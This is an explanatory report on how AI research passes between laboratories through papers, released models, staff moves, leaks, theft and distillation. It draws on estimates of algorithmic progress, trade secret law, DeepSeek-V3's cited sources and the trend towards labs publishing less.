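# How AI research spreads between laboratories: publication, staff moves, leaks and theft

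## What passes between AI laboratories, and by which routes

An AI laboratory is an organisation, usually a company or a division of one, that builds AI systems and researches how to improve them. The leading ones, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier laboratories because their models are among the most capable at the time. They compete hard for customers and staff, but as far as outsiders can tell, their language models all derive from one design, the transformer, which researchers at Google described in a public paper in 2017. Ideas clearly spread between laboratories, some openly, through papers and released models, and some against the owner's wishes, through leaks and theft. How much spreads each way matters to companies deciding what to publish and governments deciding what to protect.

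### What can pass

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called model weights, which determine how it predicts what comes next in a stretch of text. The laboratory trains the model by feeding it huge quantities of text and repeatedly adjusting the weights so that the predictions get better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names three inputs that drive progress in this work: computing power (or "compute"), data, and advances in algorithms.

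Algorithms are the hardest input to define. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, uses the term "algorithmic insight" for a new technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system's efficiency, performance or ease of deployment. The term covers working implementations as well as ideas, but excludes weights, raw data and general knowledge that is already public. Some insights concern the training itself, as the transformer does. Others concern what happens after the main training run. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers and the laboratory trains the model towards the ones they preferred. Other insights only make a finished model cheaper to run, as when a small model drafts text and a large one checks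 it.

Much of this know-how also exists as code. A rival with a copy can run it, or read it to see which options the other engineers chose. Software written for one company's machines usually needs rework to run on another's, though.

Weights are more immediately useful, because whoever holds a model's weights can run the model and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further for their own purposes. Some developers release weights deliberately. A model is called open-weight if anyone may download its weights, whether or not the developer also releases the data and training code. Weights can also reveal some of the methods used to make them.

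A model's outputs, the answers it gives, are hard to keep from rivals because the owner sells them to every customer. A competitor can collect them and train its own model on them, a practice called distillation. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives DistilBERT as an early example. It kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from, with 40% fewer parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and about 3% of the training compute. The essay also notes that distillation makes an existing level of ability cheaper to reach but does not by itself take the copier beyond that level.

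Infrastructure designs cover custom chips, the networks that join thousands of them, and the software that keeps a training run going across the whole cluster. They are useful almost only to recipients who can build at that scale. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) cites the conviction of a former Google engineer for stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets, including custom hardware designs and training software.

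### A stolen model and a stolen idea

A thief who copies a frontier model's weights has a frontier model that same day without doing the research, but it is only one model and it becomes outdated. If he steals a research insight instead, he must still build a model to use it, but he can apply it to later models too. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge certain insights to be, in some respects, more strategically valuable than any single model.

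A thief can use a stolen training recipe only if he has compute, data and engineers who can follow it. The same file can therefore be worth a great deal to a well-funded competitor and almost nothing to a small one, and a thief without these resources may do best to sell the recipe to someone who has them. The RAND study gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback. An adversary that obtained the core technique before its inventors described it publicly would have had no model to deploy, but could have made every large language model it trained from then on much more usable. These conclusions come from reasoning informed by a workshop and interviews with 20 specialists, and the study does not measure what any particular theft was worth.

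### Six properties of an insight

RAND's researchers list four properties that affect how hard an insight is to keep secret (size, access, medium and observability) and two that affect its value to others (transferability and shelf life). Insights can be as different as the transformer's attention mechanism and a laboratory's own end-to-end training pipeline. With attention, the network calculates how much every other word in a passage bears on each word and blends in information accordingly, so it can process the whole passage in parallel instead of word by word. A training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code.

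The attention mechanism is small enough to explain in a few sentences, and participants in the RAND workshop said that an insight of this kind could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A pipeline is too large to recite, so a person has to copy files to take it. Access is wide in both cases, meaning that many people inside the laboratory need to know the insight to do their jobs. But a laboratory can divide a pipeline among teams so that few people hold all of it, which is hardly possible with an idea that takes a minute to explain.

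The medium is where an insight is stored. A pipeline is stored in code, configuration files and design documents, and also in tacit knowledge, which is people's unwritten know-how, such as what to try when a training run goes wrong. Observability is how well outsiders can detect an insight from the finished product. Rivals can sometimes infer part of a model's architecture from its benchmark scores, outputs and response speed, but many tricks inside a pipeline leave no visible trace.

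The attention mechanism is valuable to other laboratories because it works across model families and tasks, while a pipeline suits its owner's machines and data. How long an insight stays valuable depends on how soon something better appears and how soon somebody else finds the same thing independently. Attention has stayed useful since 2017, which is exceptional, and some insights give an advantage for only a few weeks.

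Insights that take more information to convey are easier to guard, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an insight's size and its value. They cite the attention mechanism, which is valuable but can be conveyed briefly.

### How much better algorithms are worth

Researchers usually measure better algorithms by how much compute they save. If a new method lets a laboratory reach the same result with half the compute, the laboratory can do twice as much with its existing computers. Its effective compute, which is its actual computing power multiplied by this gain in efficiency, has doubled.

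The most widely used estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every 8.4 months. RAND's researchers round this to eight months, which means efficiency grows by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, each year. A result that took 1,000 units of compute at the start takes about 354 after one year and 125 after two. Training compute for the largest models has also risen roughly fivefold a year, so effective compute has grown about fourteenfold a year.

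That estimate covers only the main training run, from 2012 to 2023. Newer work gives a much wider range. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability and fitted the formula C = k log F + b, where C is a model's capability, F its training compute, k the gain from extra compute, and b the quality of its algorithms. They estimated k at 0.168, the average for three families of Meta's Llama models, because the members of each family share a recipe and differ mainly in scale. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. But k varies widely between the three families, and the Llama 3.1 family alone would imply a factor of twenty.

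The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic AI risk, gives a faster rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The post tracks the least training compute that has been enough to reach each score on a common index. The rates for individual score levels range from about 2 to about 30,000 times a year, so the headline figure depends heavily on how they are averaged. In the discussion below the post, its author accepted that developers of later models may tune them more closely to the benchmarks, which would inflate the result.

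At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds data and model size fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a figure for the cost of running open-weight models, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Training, at fixed data and model size | 1.6× | – |
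| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 231 models, 2012–2023, main training run | 2.7× (from 8.4 months) | 1.8–6.3× |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Running open-weight models | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× |
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute for a given capability score | 6× | 1–50× |
| Epoch AI | Essayist's own guess, all training included | 10× | 2–50× |
| MIRI | Reaching a level others have already reached, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–200× around an overall guess of 20× |

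These figures do not all measure the same thing, so none of them alone gives the rate of progress. The evidence supports little more precision than "several times a year". The Epoch AI essay adds that much of the gain may come from better training data rather than new algorithms. RAND's definition of insights includes methods for cleaning and selecting data, but not the data themselves.

How much compute a borrowed idea saves may depend on the scale at which a laboratory uses it, although the usual calculation assumes the same proportional saving for everyone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this assumption by removing well-known improvements from small models and measuring what was lost. Together with other gains taken from the literature, these improvements explained less than a hundredfold saving, against an earlier estimate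 of 22,000-fold for 2012 to 2023. They argue that most of the gap comes from changes that save a larger share of compute at larger scale. The switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one step at a time, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 at a modest performance target and 29 at a stricter one. They estimate that this switch and a later correction to the balance between model size and data account for 88% of the gains, measured logarithmically, that they could reconstruct at 2023 levels of compute.

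If this result is right, recipients who already have large computers benefit most from the best ideas, which fits RAND's point about stolen recipes. But the experiments were tiny, and the Epoch AI essay objects that the result requires extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude of compute.

### What the law protects

Laboratories rarely patent training techniques and license them to rivals. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes trade secrets as the default protection for algorithms and source code, partly because copyright and patents suit them poorly. In the United States, the Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model jury instruction for the federal courts that cover California, sets out three conditions for a trade secret. The information must be secret, meaning that others who could profit from it neither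 generally know it nor can readily discover it by proper means. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because it is secret. Most states apply a similar test under their own statutes, as National Law Review explains.

Trade secret law leaves a good deal unprotected. A published method is no longer secret, so Google could not have claimed the transformer as a trade secret after publishing it in 2017. A rival that works out a secret method for itself may use it freely, because the federal statute excludes independent derivation and reverse engineering from its definition of "improper means" (GovInfo, 2021).

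Trade secret law also doesn't cover an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) treats this as one reason why expertise spreads when researchers change jobs. But under the Ninth Circuit instruction, facts that an employee has only memorised can still be trade secrets if they meet the three conditions. The exact settings of an unpublished training run may therefore be a trade secret even if a researcher carries them only in her memory, while her sense of which experiments are worth running is probably general skill that she is free to use elsewhere.

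### Where ideas start and how they spread

Knowing where new ideas originate is little help in working out how they spread, and vice versa. A laboratory might get most of its best ideas from its own staff and still owe its position to what it learned elsewhere, or the reverse.

A thief can only take an idea that somebody has already found. Theft therefore mainly affects catch-up, in which a laboratory reaches a capability that another already has, and has much less effect on how fast the best capability anywhere advances. It could still push the frontier forward if the recipient combined a stolen idea with good ones of its own. Laboratories that are catching up also have advantages that involve no secrets. For example, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* points out that one company's success shows everybody else that the capability is possible.

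An idea can travel from one laboratory to another by six routes:

- published research, including preprints, which are papers that researchers make public, usually on the repository arXiv, before or without peer review;
- released models, which rivals can use, test and, where the weights are open, take apart;
- people who change employer and bring what they know;
- leaks, in which confidential material becomes public by accident or through someone who had access to it;
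- theft, the deliberate taking of confidential material without permission, by an insider or an intruder (espionage is theft for, or meant to benefit, a foreign state, and in loose use a competitor);
- distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

The same idea can take several of these routes at once. A training recipe may exist in code, in an internal document and in the memories of the people who wrote it, and a public paper may already describe half of it. A single route's contribution is therefore how much sooner a rival gets the idea than it would have through the other routes alone.

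## How published papers carry results from one laboratory to another

A published paper reaches every rival laboratory at once, and rivals need no inside contact to use it. The result usually begins as an internal experiment in which researchers change one part of a training recipe and compare small models trained with and without the change. If the laboratory decides to publish, the researchers post a preprint and sometimes the code. People elsewhere then try the method on their own data and machines. If it still helps, another laboratory may use it in a full training run, often after altering it. That laboratory may then publish the altered version, which the original laboratory can read.

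Multi-token prediction went through most of these steps within a year. A language model normally learns to predict only the next token (a word or piece of a word). At a conference in July 2024, Gloeckle and colleagues from Meta presented a method for training a model to predict several tokens ahead, using separate parts of the network that work in parallel. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek, 2024) describes how engineers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, changed the method so that each prediction builds on the one before. They tried this on two models with about 16 billion and 229 billion parameters, keeping the data and the rest of the design the same.

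The larger model's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, rose from 44.5 to 53.7. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 67.5 to 66.6, but most other scores improved. DeepSeek then used the method in the full training run for DeepSeek-V3 and published its version in December 2024, five months after the conference.

### What arXiv checks, and how much it receives

Most AI preprints appear on arXiv, where anyone can read them for free. According to *Volunteer Moderators*, a page on arXiv's website, hundreds of volunteer experts quickly check whether submissions are in the right category and likely to interest professional researchers. If a submission looks acceptable, the moderator does nothing and the paper goes up, as the vast majority do. Moderation is not peer review, and moderators don't send authors comments on their work. Rival laboratories can therefore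 read about a new method well before any journal or conference has judged it, but they have to find out for themselves whether it works.

Researchers have many papers to choose from. *Monthly Submissions*, arXiv's running count, put the total since August 1991 at 2,980,812 on 12 March 2026. arXiv numbers its papers in sequence within each month, so the numbers also give a rough idea of the current pace. The first paper in the listing *Machine Learning* (2026) on Monday 16 March 2026 was number 12,351 for that month. The first in the listing *Statistics* (2026) on Monday 16 November was number 17,390, about 40% higher at the same point in the month. Both numbers cover every field on arXiv, so they are only a loose guide to machine learning.

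Some of the growth is of little use. According to the technology news site The Decoder, arXiv attributes the surge partly to generative AI, which makes certain kinds of paper easy to mass-produce, and says many of the review articles it receives are little more than annotated bibliographies. In computer science, it now accepts review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them. The rule does not delay new methods, because it exempts ordinary research papers. But laboratories still have to decide which few of the thousands of new papers are worth the compute needed to test them.

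### From the transformer to the scaling laws

Other laboratories could learn from Google's 2017 paper how to build a transformer, but not how large to make it or how much text to train it on. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI addressed both questions in 2020 by publishing scaling laws, formulas that predict how a model's errors fall as the model grows or trains on more data. A laboratory can use these formulas to plan an expensive training run from the results of cheaper ones. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with more compute to use it mainly for larger models and to increase the training text more slowly.

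Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a correction in 2022, which goes by the name of their model, Chinchilla. Their formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is its number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in its training text. E is the error that no amount of scaling would remove, and A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fit to experiments. A training run takes roughly C = 6ND of compute, so with a fixed compute budget a larger model must train on less text. Minimising L under that constraint gives a best N proportional to C^(β/(α+β)) and a best D proportional to C^(α/(α+β)).

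Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, which is what the formula gives when α and β are equal. Both then grow with the square root of compute, so a laboratory with a hundred times more compute should train a model ten times larger on ten times more text.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute the correction saves. The two rules perform almost equally well within the range of sizes that Kaplan and colleagues tested, and diverge only at larger scales. At the compute levels of 2023, a developer following the Chinchilla rule would have needed 3.7 times less compute than one following the older rule. *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a similar figure, a factor of two to four for the largest models of its time. Both figures assume that developers were following the older rule, and for many models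 outsiders don't know which rule the developers used.

In 2024, Porian and colleagues and, separately, Pearce and Song explained why the first estimate was wrong. The OpenAI researchers had used small models and had left out the embedding parameters, the part of the network that turns tokens into numbers. They had also given every model the same length of warm-up, the early part of training when the adjustments to the weights gradually get larger. Outsiders corrected a leading laboratory's published result after two years and explained the error after four. Any developer that read the 2022 paper could apply the correction in its next run, since it only had to divide the budget differently and needed no new code or chips.

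### What DeepSeek-V3 took from public papers

DeepSeek-V3 is a good case for tracing ideas to their sources because DeepSeek released the weights and wrote a long technical report that cites earlier work for most of the design. The company trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, in a main run of less than two months. In the company's own tests, it performed about as well as leading closed models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table lists the model's main ingredients and the papers that the report cites for them. The years come from the report's reference list, which sometimes gives a later published version instead of the first preprint.

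| Ingredient | Paper cited | Laboratory and year | What DeepSeek did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | *Attention Is All You Need* | Google, 2017 | Kept the basic framework |
| Mixture of experts | *GShard* | Google, 2021 | Made the experts smaller and added one that every token uses |
| Balancing work between experts | *Switch Transformers* | Google, 2021 | Replaced most of the usual penalty with an adjustable bias |
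| Latent attention | *DeepSeek-V2* | DeepSeek, 2024 | Reused its own design |
| Rotary position encoding | *RoFormer* | Zhuiyi Technology, 2024 | Moved it to a separate small part of the attention mechanism |
| Multi-token prediction | *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* | Meta, 2024 | Made the predictions sequential |
| Low-precision training | *Mixed Precision Training*; *FP8-LM* | Baidu and Nvidia, 2017; Microsoft, 2023 | Added finer scaling and more exact sums |
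| Scheduling work across chips | *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism* | Sea AI Lab, 2023 | Wrote a new schedule that hides communication time |
| Dividing memory across chips | *ZeRO* | Microsoft, 2020 | Used its first stage |
| AdamW, the rule for adjusting weights | *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* | University of Freiburg, 2017 | Stored its running averages in fewer bits |
| Handling longer inputs | *YaRN* | Nous Research and others, 2023 | Extended inputs in two steps to 128,000 tokens |
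| Packing documents together | *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* | Amazon, 2024 | Let the model attend across packed documents |
| Reinforcement learning from groups of answers | *DeepSeekMath* | DeepSeek, 2024 | Reused its own method |
| Feedback from a model | *Constitutional AI* | Anthropic, 2022 | Had V3 vote on answers to open-ended questions |

Twelve of the fourteen rows cite work from outside DeepSeek, and nine of those cite at least some work from American companies. The table shows that DeepSeek borrowed widely and altered much of what it borrowed, but one report from one Chinese company can't show how often Chinese laboratories in general draw on American ones.

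The mixture of experts is an example. Each expert is a small network inside a layer of the model, and a router chooses a few of them for each token, so the model can hold many more weights than it uses for any one token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. In most of its layers, the router picks eight of 256 experts, plus one that every token uses.

Routers tend to overuse some experts, which wastes the chips that hold the others. Google's papers describe the usual remedy, which is to penalise imbalance during training, but too strong a penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias, which the router adds to that expert's score when choosing between experts. After every training step, the software slightly lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. In a test on a 229-billion-parameter model, this method raised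 the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 70.7 to 74.5, while MMLU fell from 68.3 to 67.2. V3 kept a very small penalty as a safeguard.

Latent attention saves memory when the model is running. For every token it has already processed, an ordinary transformer stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which it uses to process later tokens. With V3's dimensions (128 attention heads of 128 numbers each), that would be 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. V3 stores 576, about 57 times fewer. Of these, 512 form a compressed list from which it can reconstruct the keys and values, and the other 64 encode position.

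DeepSeek's contribution to low-precision training was mostly engineering. Chips can multiply eight-bit numbers up to twice as fast as sixteen-bit ones, but eight bits cover a narrow range, and a single very large value can make the software round all the others too coarsely. DeepSeek therefore scaled values in groups of 128 instead of all together. Its engineers also found that the H800 chip kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up products, which caused errors of nearly 2% in one test. They moved the partial sums to more precise circuits at short intervals, and cited CUTLASS, a public code library from Nvidia, for the technique. In trials on models of about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, the training error stayed within 0.25% of that of a sixteen-bit run.

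DeepSeek developed its group method for reinforcement learning in-house. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the training software compares each answer's score with the group's average. Other methods estimate this baseline with a second model, typically as large as the first, which DeepSeek's method doesn't need.

The dates of the cited preprints indicate roughly how fast ideas spread. Amazon's document-packing paper came out in April 2024, eight months before DeepSeek's V3 report. *YaRN* came out in September 2023, also eight months before DeepSeek published its previous model, V2, which already used the technique, in May 2024. Microsoft's *FP8-LM* preceded V3 by fourteen months. DeepSeek must have started using each method before writing about it, so the real delays were shorter. But these examples cover only ideas that DeepSeek adopted, and the ideas in a typical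 preprint may be adopted much later or never.

DeepSeek's own additions spread in the same way. It published latent attention in May 2024. By February 2025, *Towards Economical Inference* (2025) had presented a way to fit it to other transformer-based models, and *TransMLA*, which had a similar aim, appeared the same month. In June, *Hardware-Centric Analysis of DeepSeek's Multi-Head Latent Attention* (2025) examined how the design runs on chips.

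### What a list of citations leaves out

A reference list can omit public sources as well as secret ones. V3 uses RMSNorm, which keeps the numbers inside a network at a steady size, and SwiGLU, a formula applied inside each expert. DeepSeek cites no paper for either, though both are common public techniques. A team may also cite a paper as a courtesy to people who published first, even though it had already found the method on its own. The evidence of influence is stronger for multi-token prediction and document packing, because DeepSeek writes that earlier papers inspired its work on them.

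The report is much less open about data. It gives the amount of text and mentions a higher share of mathematics and code than in V2, but it does not name the sources. It also does not describe the research that led to the final design. DeepSeek's well-known cost estimate of $5.576 million assumes a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and covers only the official training run. It excludes all earlier experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. Anyone copying the design can skip many of those experiments, but can't tell from the report how many there were or what they cost.

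DeepSeek's bibliography shows that most of the design had a public source, though it would not show whether DeepSeek also learned something from a new employee, a leaked document or a rival's model. If DeepSeek did first learn some of these published methods secretly, it would have saved only the time until it read about them in public.

### How much progress came from published ideas

Studies that attribute past progress to individual inventions give a broader view than one company's bibliography. Gundlach and colleagues use f(C), a function of scale, for the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed. The new method needs only C/f(C) to match what the old one achieves with compute C.

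Researchers compared three kinds of model at sizes from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters: an LSTM, a modern transformer, and a "retro" transformer without several improvements made since 2017. As compute increased, errors fell at nearly the same rate in the two transformers, so the later improvements save a similar proportion of compute at any scale. The LSTM's errors fell more slowly, so the transformer's advantage grows with compute.

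Extending these trends to the compute levels of 2023, they estimate that switching from LSTMs to transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. The Chinchilla correction contributed a factor of 3.7 and all the other improvements together about 2.6, for a combined factor of roughly 3,360. Compared by their logarithms, because the factors multiply, the transformer accounts for 72% of the total, the Chinchilla rule for about 16%, and everything else for about 12%. Google and DeepMind published the two largest contributions, so any laboratory with enough compute could use them.

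*Algorithmic progress in language models* gave the transformer a much smaller role. It fitted a statistical model to results from 103 transformers and 127 other language models and estimated that the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7. That was about 20% of all algorithmic gains, or nearly two years of progress at the average rate. The two studies differ partly because this earlier one estimated the transformer's effect as a fixed proportional reduction in error, while the later one, by Gundlach and colleagues, measured how the transformer's advantage grows with size and projected that growth far beyond the sizes tested. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their result is sensitive to the LSTM's measured trend, and that more careful tuning might have improved the LSTM.

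Neither study separates published ideas from secret ones. Gundlach and colleagues could only test methods they knew about, and they note that their list may miss less widely known innovations. The earlier estimate of 22,000 is 6.5 times their total. Better data, improved ways of splitting text into tokens, errors in the extrapolation, or many small inventions could each explain part of the gap, and some of those inventions may be secret. Even if the full 22,000 is correct, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule would account for about 70% of the gains on a logarithmic scale.

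That share may well be lower today. The study stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning and models that reason at length before answering. The leading laboratories also publish less now than they did when the transformer appeared.

A laboratory that adopts several published methods at once should also expect a smaller gain than their separate results suggest. Gundlach and colleagues measured gains for individual changes that multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but a model with all the changes improved by a factor of only 7.9.

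Lack of compute can limit the benefit further. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if a developer has enough compute to exploit them. In that case, a laboratory already short of compute would gain nothing from a new preprint until it bought more chips.

### Do papers leave out what makes a method work?

A common objection is that papers describe the idea but omit the settings and tricks needed to make it work, so the know-how stays with the inventors. Some evidence supports this. For *Algorithmic progress in language models*, researchers collected data on more than 400 models, mostly from about 200 papers, but could use only about 60% of the models. For the rest, they lacked at least one basic fact the analysis needed, such as the number of parameters or the size of the training dataset.

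Missing settings can also easily lead someone following a paper to conclude that a sound method has failed. Srećković and colleagues found in 2025 that, with the right settings, the difference on transformers was very small between SGD, a simple rule for adjusting a model's weights, and Adam, the more elaborate rule on which AdamW builds. Researchers had long believed that SGD was inherently worse for transformers. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer with SGD using batches of more than 128 examples.

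Other results have held up when separate groups tried them. Gundlach and colleagues compared their transformers with those of Porian and colleagues, using the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and slightly different data. The Gundlach group's scaling exponent, which measures how steeply errors fall as compute grows, was 0.093, within the Porian group's range of 0.092 to 0.106. Hoffmann and colleagues had reported 0.154 with a different tokenizer and different data. The general method carried over well between groups, but a laboratory can't copy the constants from another group's paper and expect them to fit its own training run.

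Some papers also contain much of the missing know-how. DeepSeek's report on V3 gives the number and width of the model's layers, the learning rate (the size of the adjustments to the weights) at each stage of training, and the schedule for increasing the batch size from 3,072 to 15,360. It also describes how a 16-billion-parameter model became unstable and stopped learning properly when engineers scaled certain values in blocks of 128 by 128 during eight-bit training. A rival can avoid the same mistake without paying for the experiment. It would still have to assemble its own training data, and the report doesn't give detailed instructions for that.

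Scale is a harder problem for anyone checking a paper on a small budget. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an invention can bring modest gains in small experiments and large gains only in big ones, as the transformer and the Chinchilla rule did, and that some methods might even do harm at small scale and help at large scale. A laboratory that tests every new idea on small models could therefore reject a good one. This is partly why a report on a very large training run is useful to rivals. The V3 report gave them evidence that eight-bit training could work for a model of 671 billion parameters, which no small replication could have provided.

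## Why laboratories publish, and why the leading ones now publish less

DeepSeek could take most of V3's design from public papers because companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft had chosen to publish them. A company that finds a better training method can also publish it late or not at all. Since 2019 the leading American laboratories have increasingly held back the details that would help a rival most.

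### What a laboratory gains by publishing

Publishing helps a laboratory hire, because researchers build their reputations on papers and some will turn down an employer that keeps their work secret. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, wrote in a January 2016 email, which OpenAI released in 2024, that sharing everything was right for the time being because it attracted recruits. He expected OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI.

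DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, attracted many academics with the promise of open-ended research. In 2022 it produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers, according to figures in Sifted, a news site about European start-ups. By April 2025 it had tightened its publication rules, and its hiring position has weakened. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by the data company Zeki of research and engineering staff at ten companies. Of the researchers and engineers whom these companies hired in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, DeepMind took 49% in 2022–23 but only 18.6% in 2025–26.

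Zeki's researchers suggest that the stricter rules may have contributed to the departures. But the current and former DeepMind staff who spoke to Nolan attributed them to rivals' pay and stock, low morale and frustration at Google's place in the AI race. Of those who left in the past year, 39% went to Anthropic or OpenAI, neither of which publishes much about how it builds its models. Publication may still attract some researchers, but laboratories can evidently hire well without it.

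Papers and released models also earn a laboratory a reputation with customers and investors. DeepSeek was little known outside China until it released V3 and, in January 2025, its reasoning model R1. It published reports and weights for both, which let outsiders check its claims.

Outsiders may also improve what a company gives away. Google released the language model BERT in 2018. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) counted the papers that studied BERT at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. The number more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or about 3% of the conference's papers. Google could read all of this work without paying for it.

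Alibaba's Qwen models have a much larger following. The Qwen team counts more than 300,000 models that other people have built from Qwen, according to *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Many are probably small variations from which Alibaba learns nothing.

A free model can also take customers from a rival that charges for one. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in an open letter in July 2024 that Meta's business did not depend on selling access to models, so it lost no revenue by giving its Llama models away. Chinese open-weight models now put similar pressure on American companies. An AI investor quoted in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* (2026) expects them to take market share and future revenue from closed American competitors.

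Releasing free models also wins companies political allies, if the Chinese blogger FuneralAI's account is right. *Open Models are the United Front of AI* describes how American officials considered restrictions after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in 2026. More than 270 companies and organisations, including Nvidia and Microsoft, signed a letter supporting open models, and the government did not ban K3. FuneralAI doubts that so many would have defended a closed model. Most signatories presumably had their own reasons to want free models.

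### From free journals to withheld recipes

Machine learning researchers had strong views about openness well before companies dominated the field. In 2001 forty members of the editorial board of the journal *Machine Learning* resigned because its publisher charged for access. They backed the new *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, which was free to read online. In 2018 more than 3,000 researchers, including senior people at Google and Facebook, pledged not to write or review for a new subscription journal from the publisher of *Nature*. Both protests were about access to published papers and did not commit companies to publishing their research.

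OpenAI went further in its founding announcement of December 2015. It promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and said it would share any patents with the world. It was more guarded in its April 2018 charter, in which it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing and planned to share more research on safety, policy and standards instead.

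The first well-known test came in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that wrote unusually fluent text. OpenAI published a paper about it but released only a small version of the model, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model that November. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes how OpenAI took the idea from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker before the public.

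Critics used the same comparison against OpenAI. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version of GPT-2 to show that a malicious group could do so too. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, told Shevlane and Dafoe that the delay for a software flaw was often only about a month. OpenAI had withheld the weights of the larger models, the training code and the data, but its paper contained enough of the method for two students with sufficient compute to produce something similar.

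OpenAI withheld far more about GPT-4. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the number of parameters (175 billion), the mix of training text and the compute used. The GPT-4 technical report of March 2023 left out all of these, as well as the architecture, hardware and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. Sutskever told The Verge, a technology news site, that competition mattered more at the time, though he expected safety to become more important.

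Rivals did learn one useful result from the report, which was that OpenAI had accurately predicted GPT-4's final training error from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. This showed them that such forecasts could work at that scale, but the report omitted the settings behind them. By keeping its recipe secret, OpenAI also lost the chance for outsiders to correct it. DeepMind had been able to correct OpenAI's scaling laws in 2022 because OpenAI had published them.

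Google became more cautious at about the same time. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Google had begun to hold papers back until it had turned the work into products. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, described stricter rules at Google DeepMind, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months before publication, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one researcher as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

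The scientists also claimed that DeepMind held back work that showed Google's models in a poor light or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Those decisions had little to do with protecting methods. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and had changed its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research.

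Six months is a long time in this field. DeepSeek, for example, reported using document packing and *YaRN* only eight months after their preprints appeared. A six-month embargo on those papers would have left DeepSeek about two months to read them, test the methods and finish a model, so it would probably not have used the methods until its next model. An embargo also makes the unpublished paper more valuable to a thief.

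### How much less laboratories disclose

Companies were less open than universities even before GPT-4. Besiroglu and colleagues sampled 565 NeurIPS papers and found 94 that presented a new model. Of these, 69 (73%) had released code. The team then modelled how the odds of release varied with the share of authors who worked in industry, controlling for the year and the number of authors.

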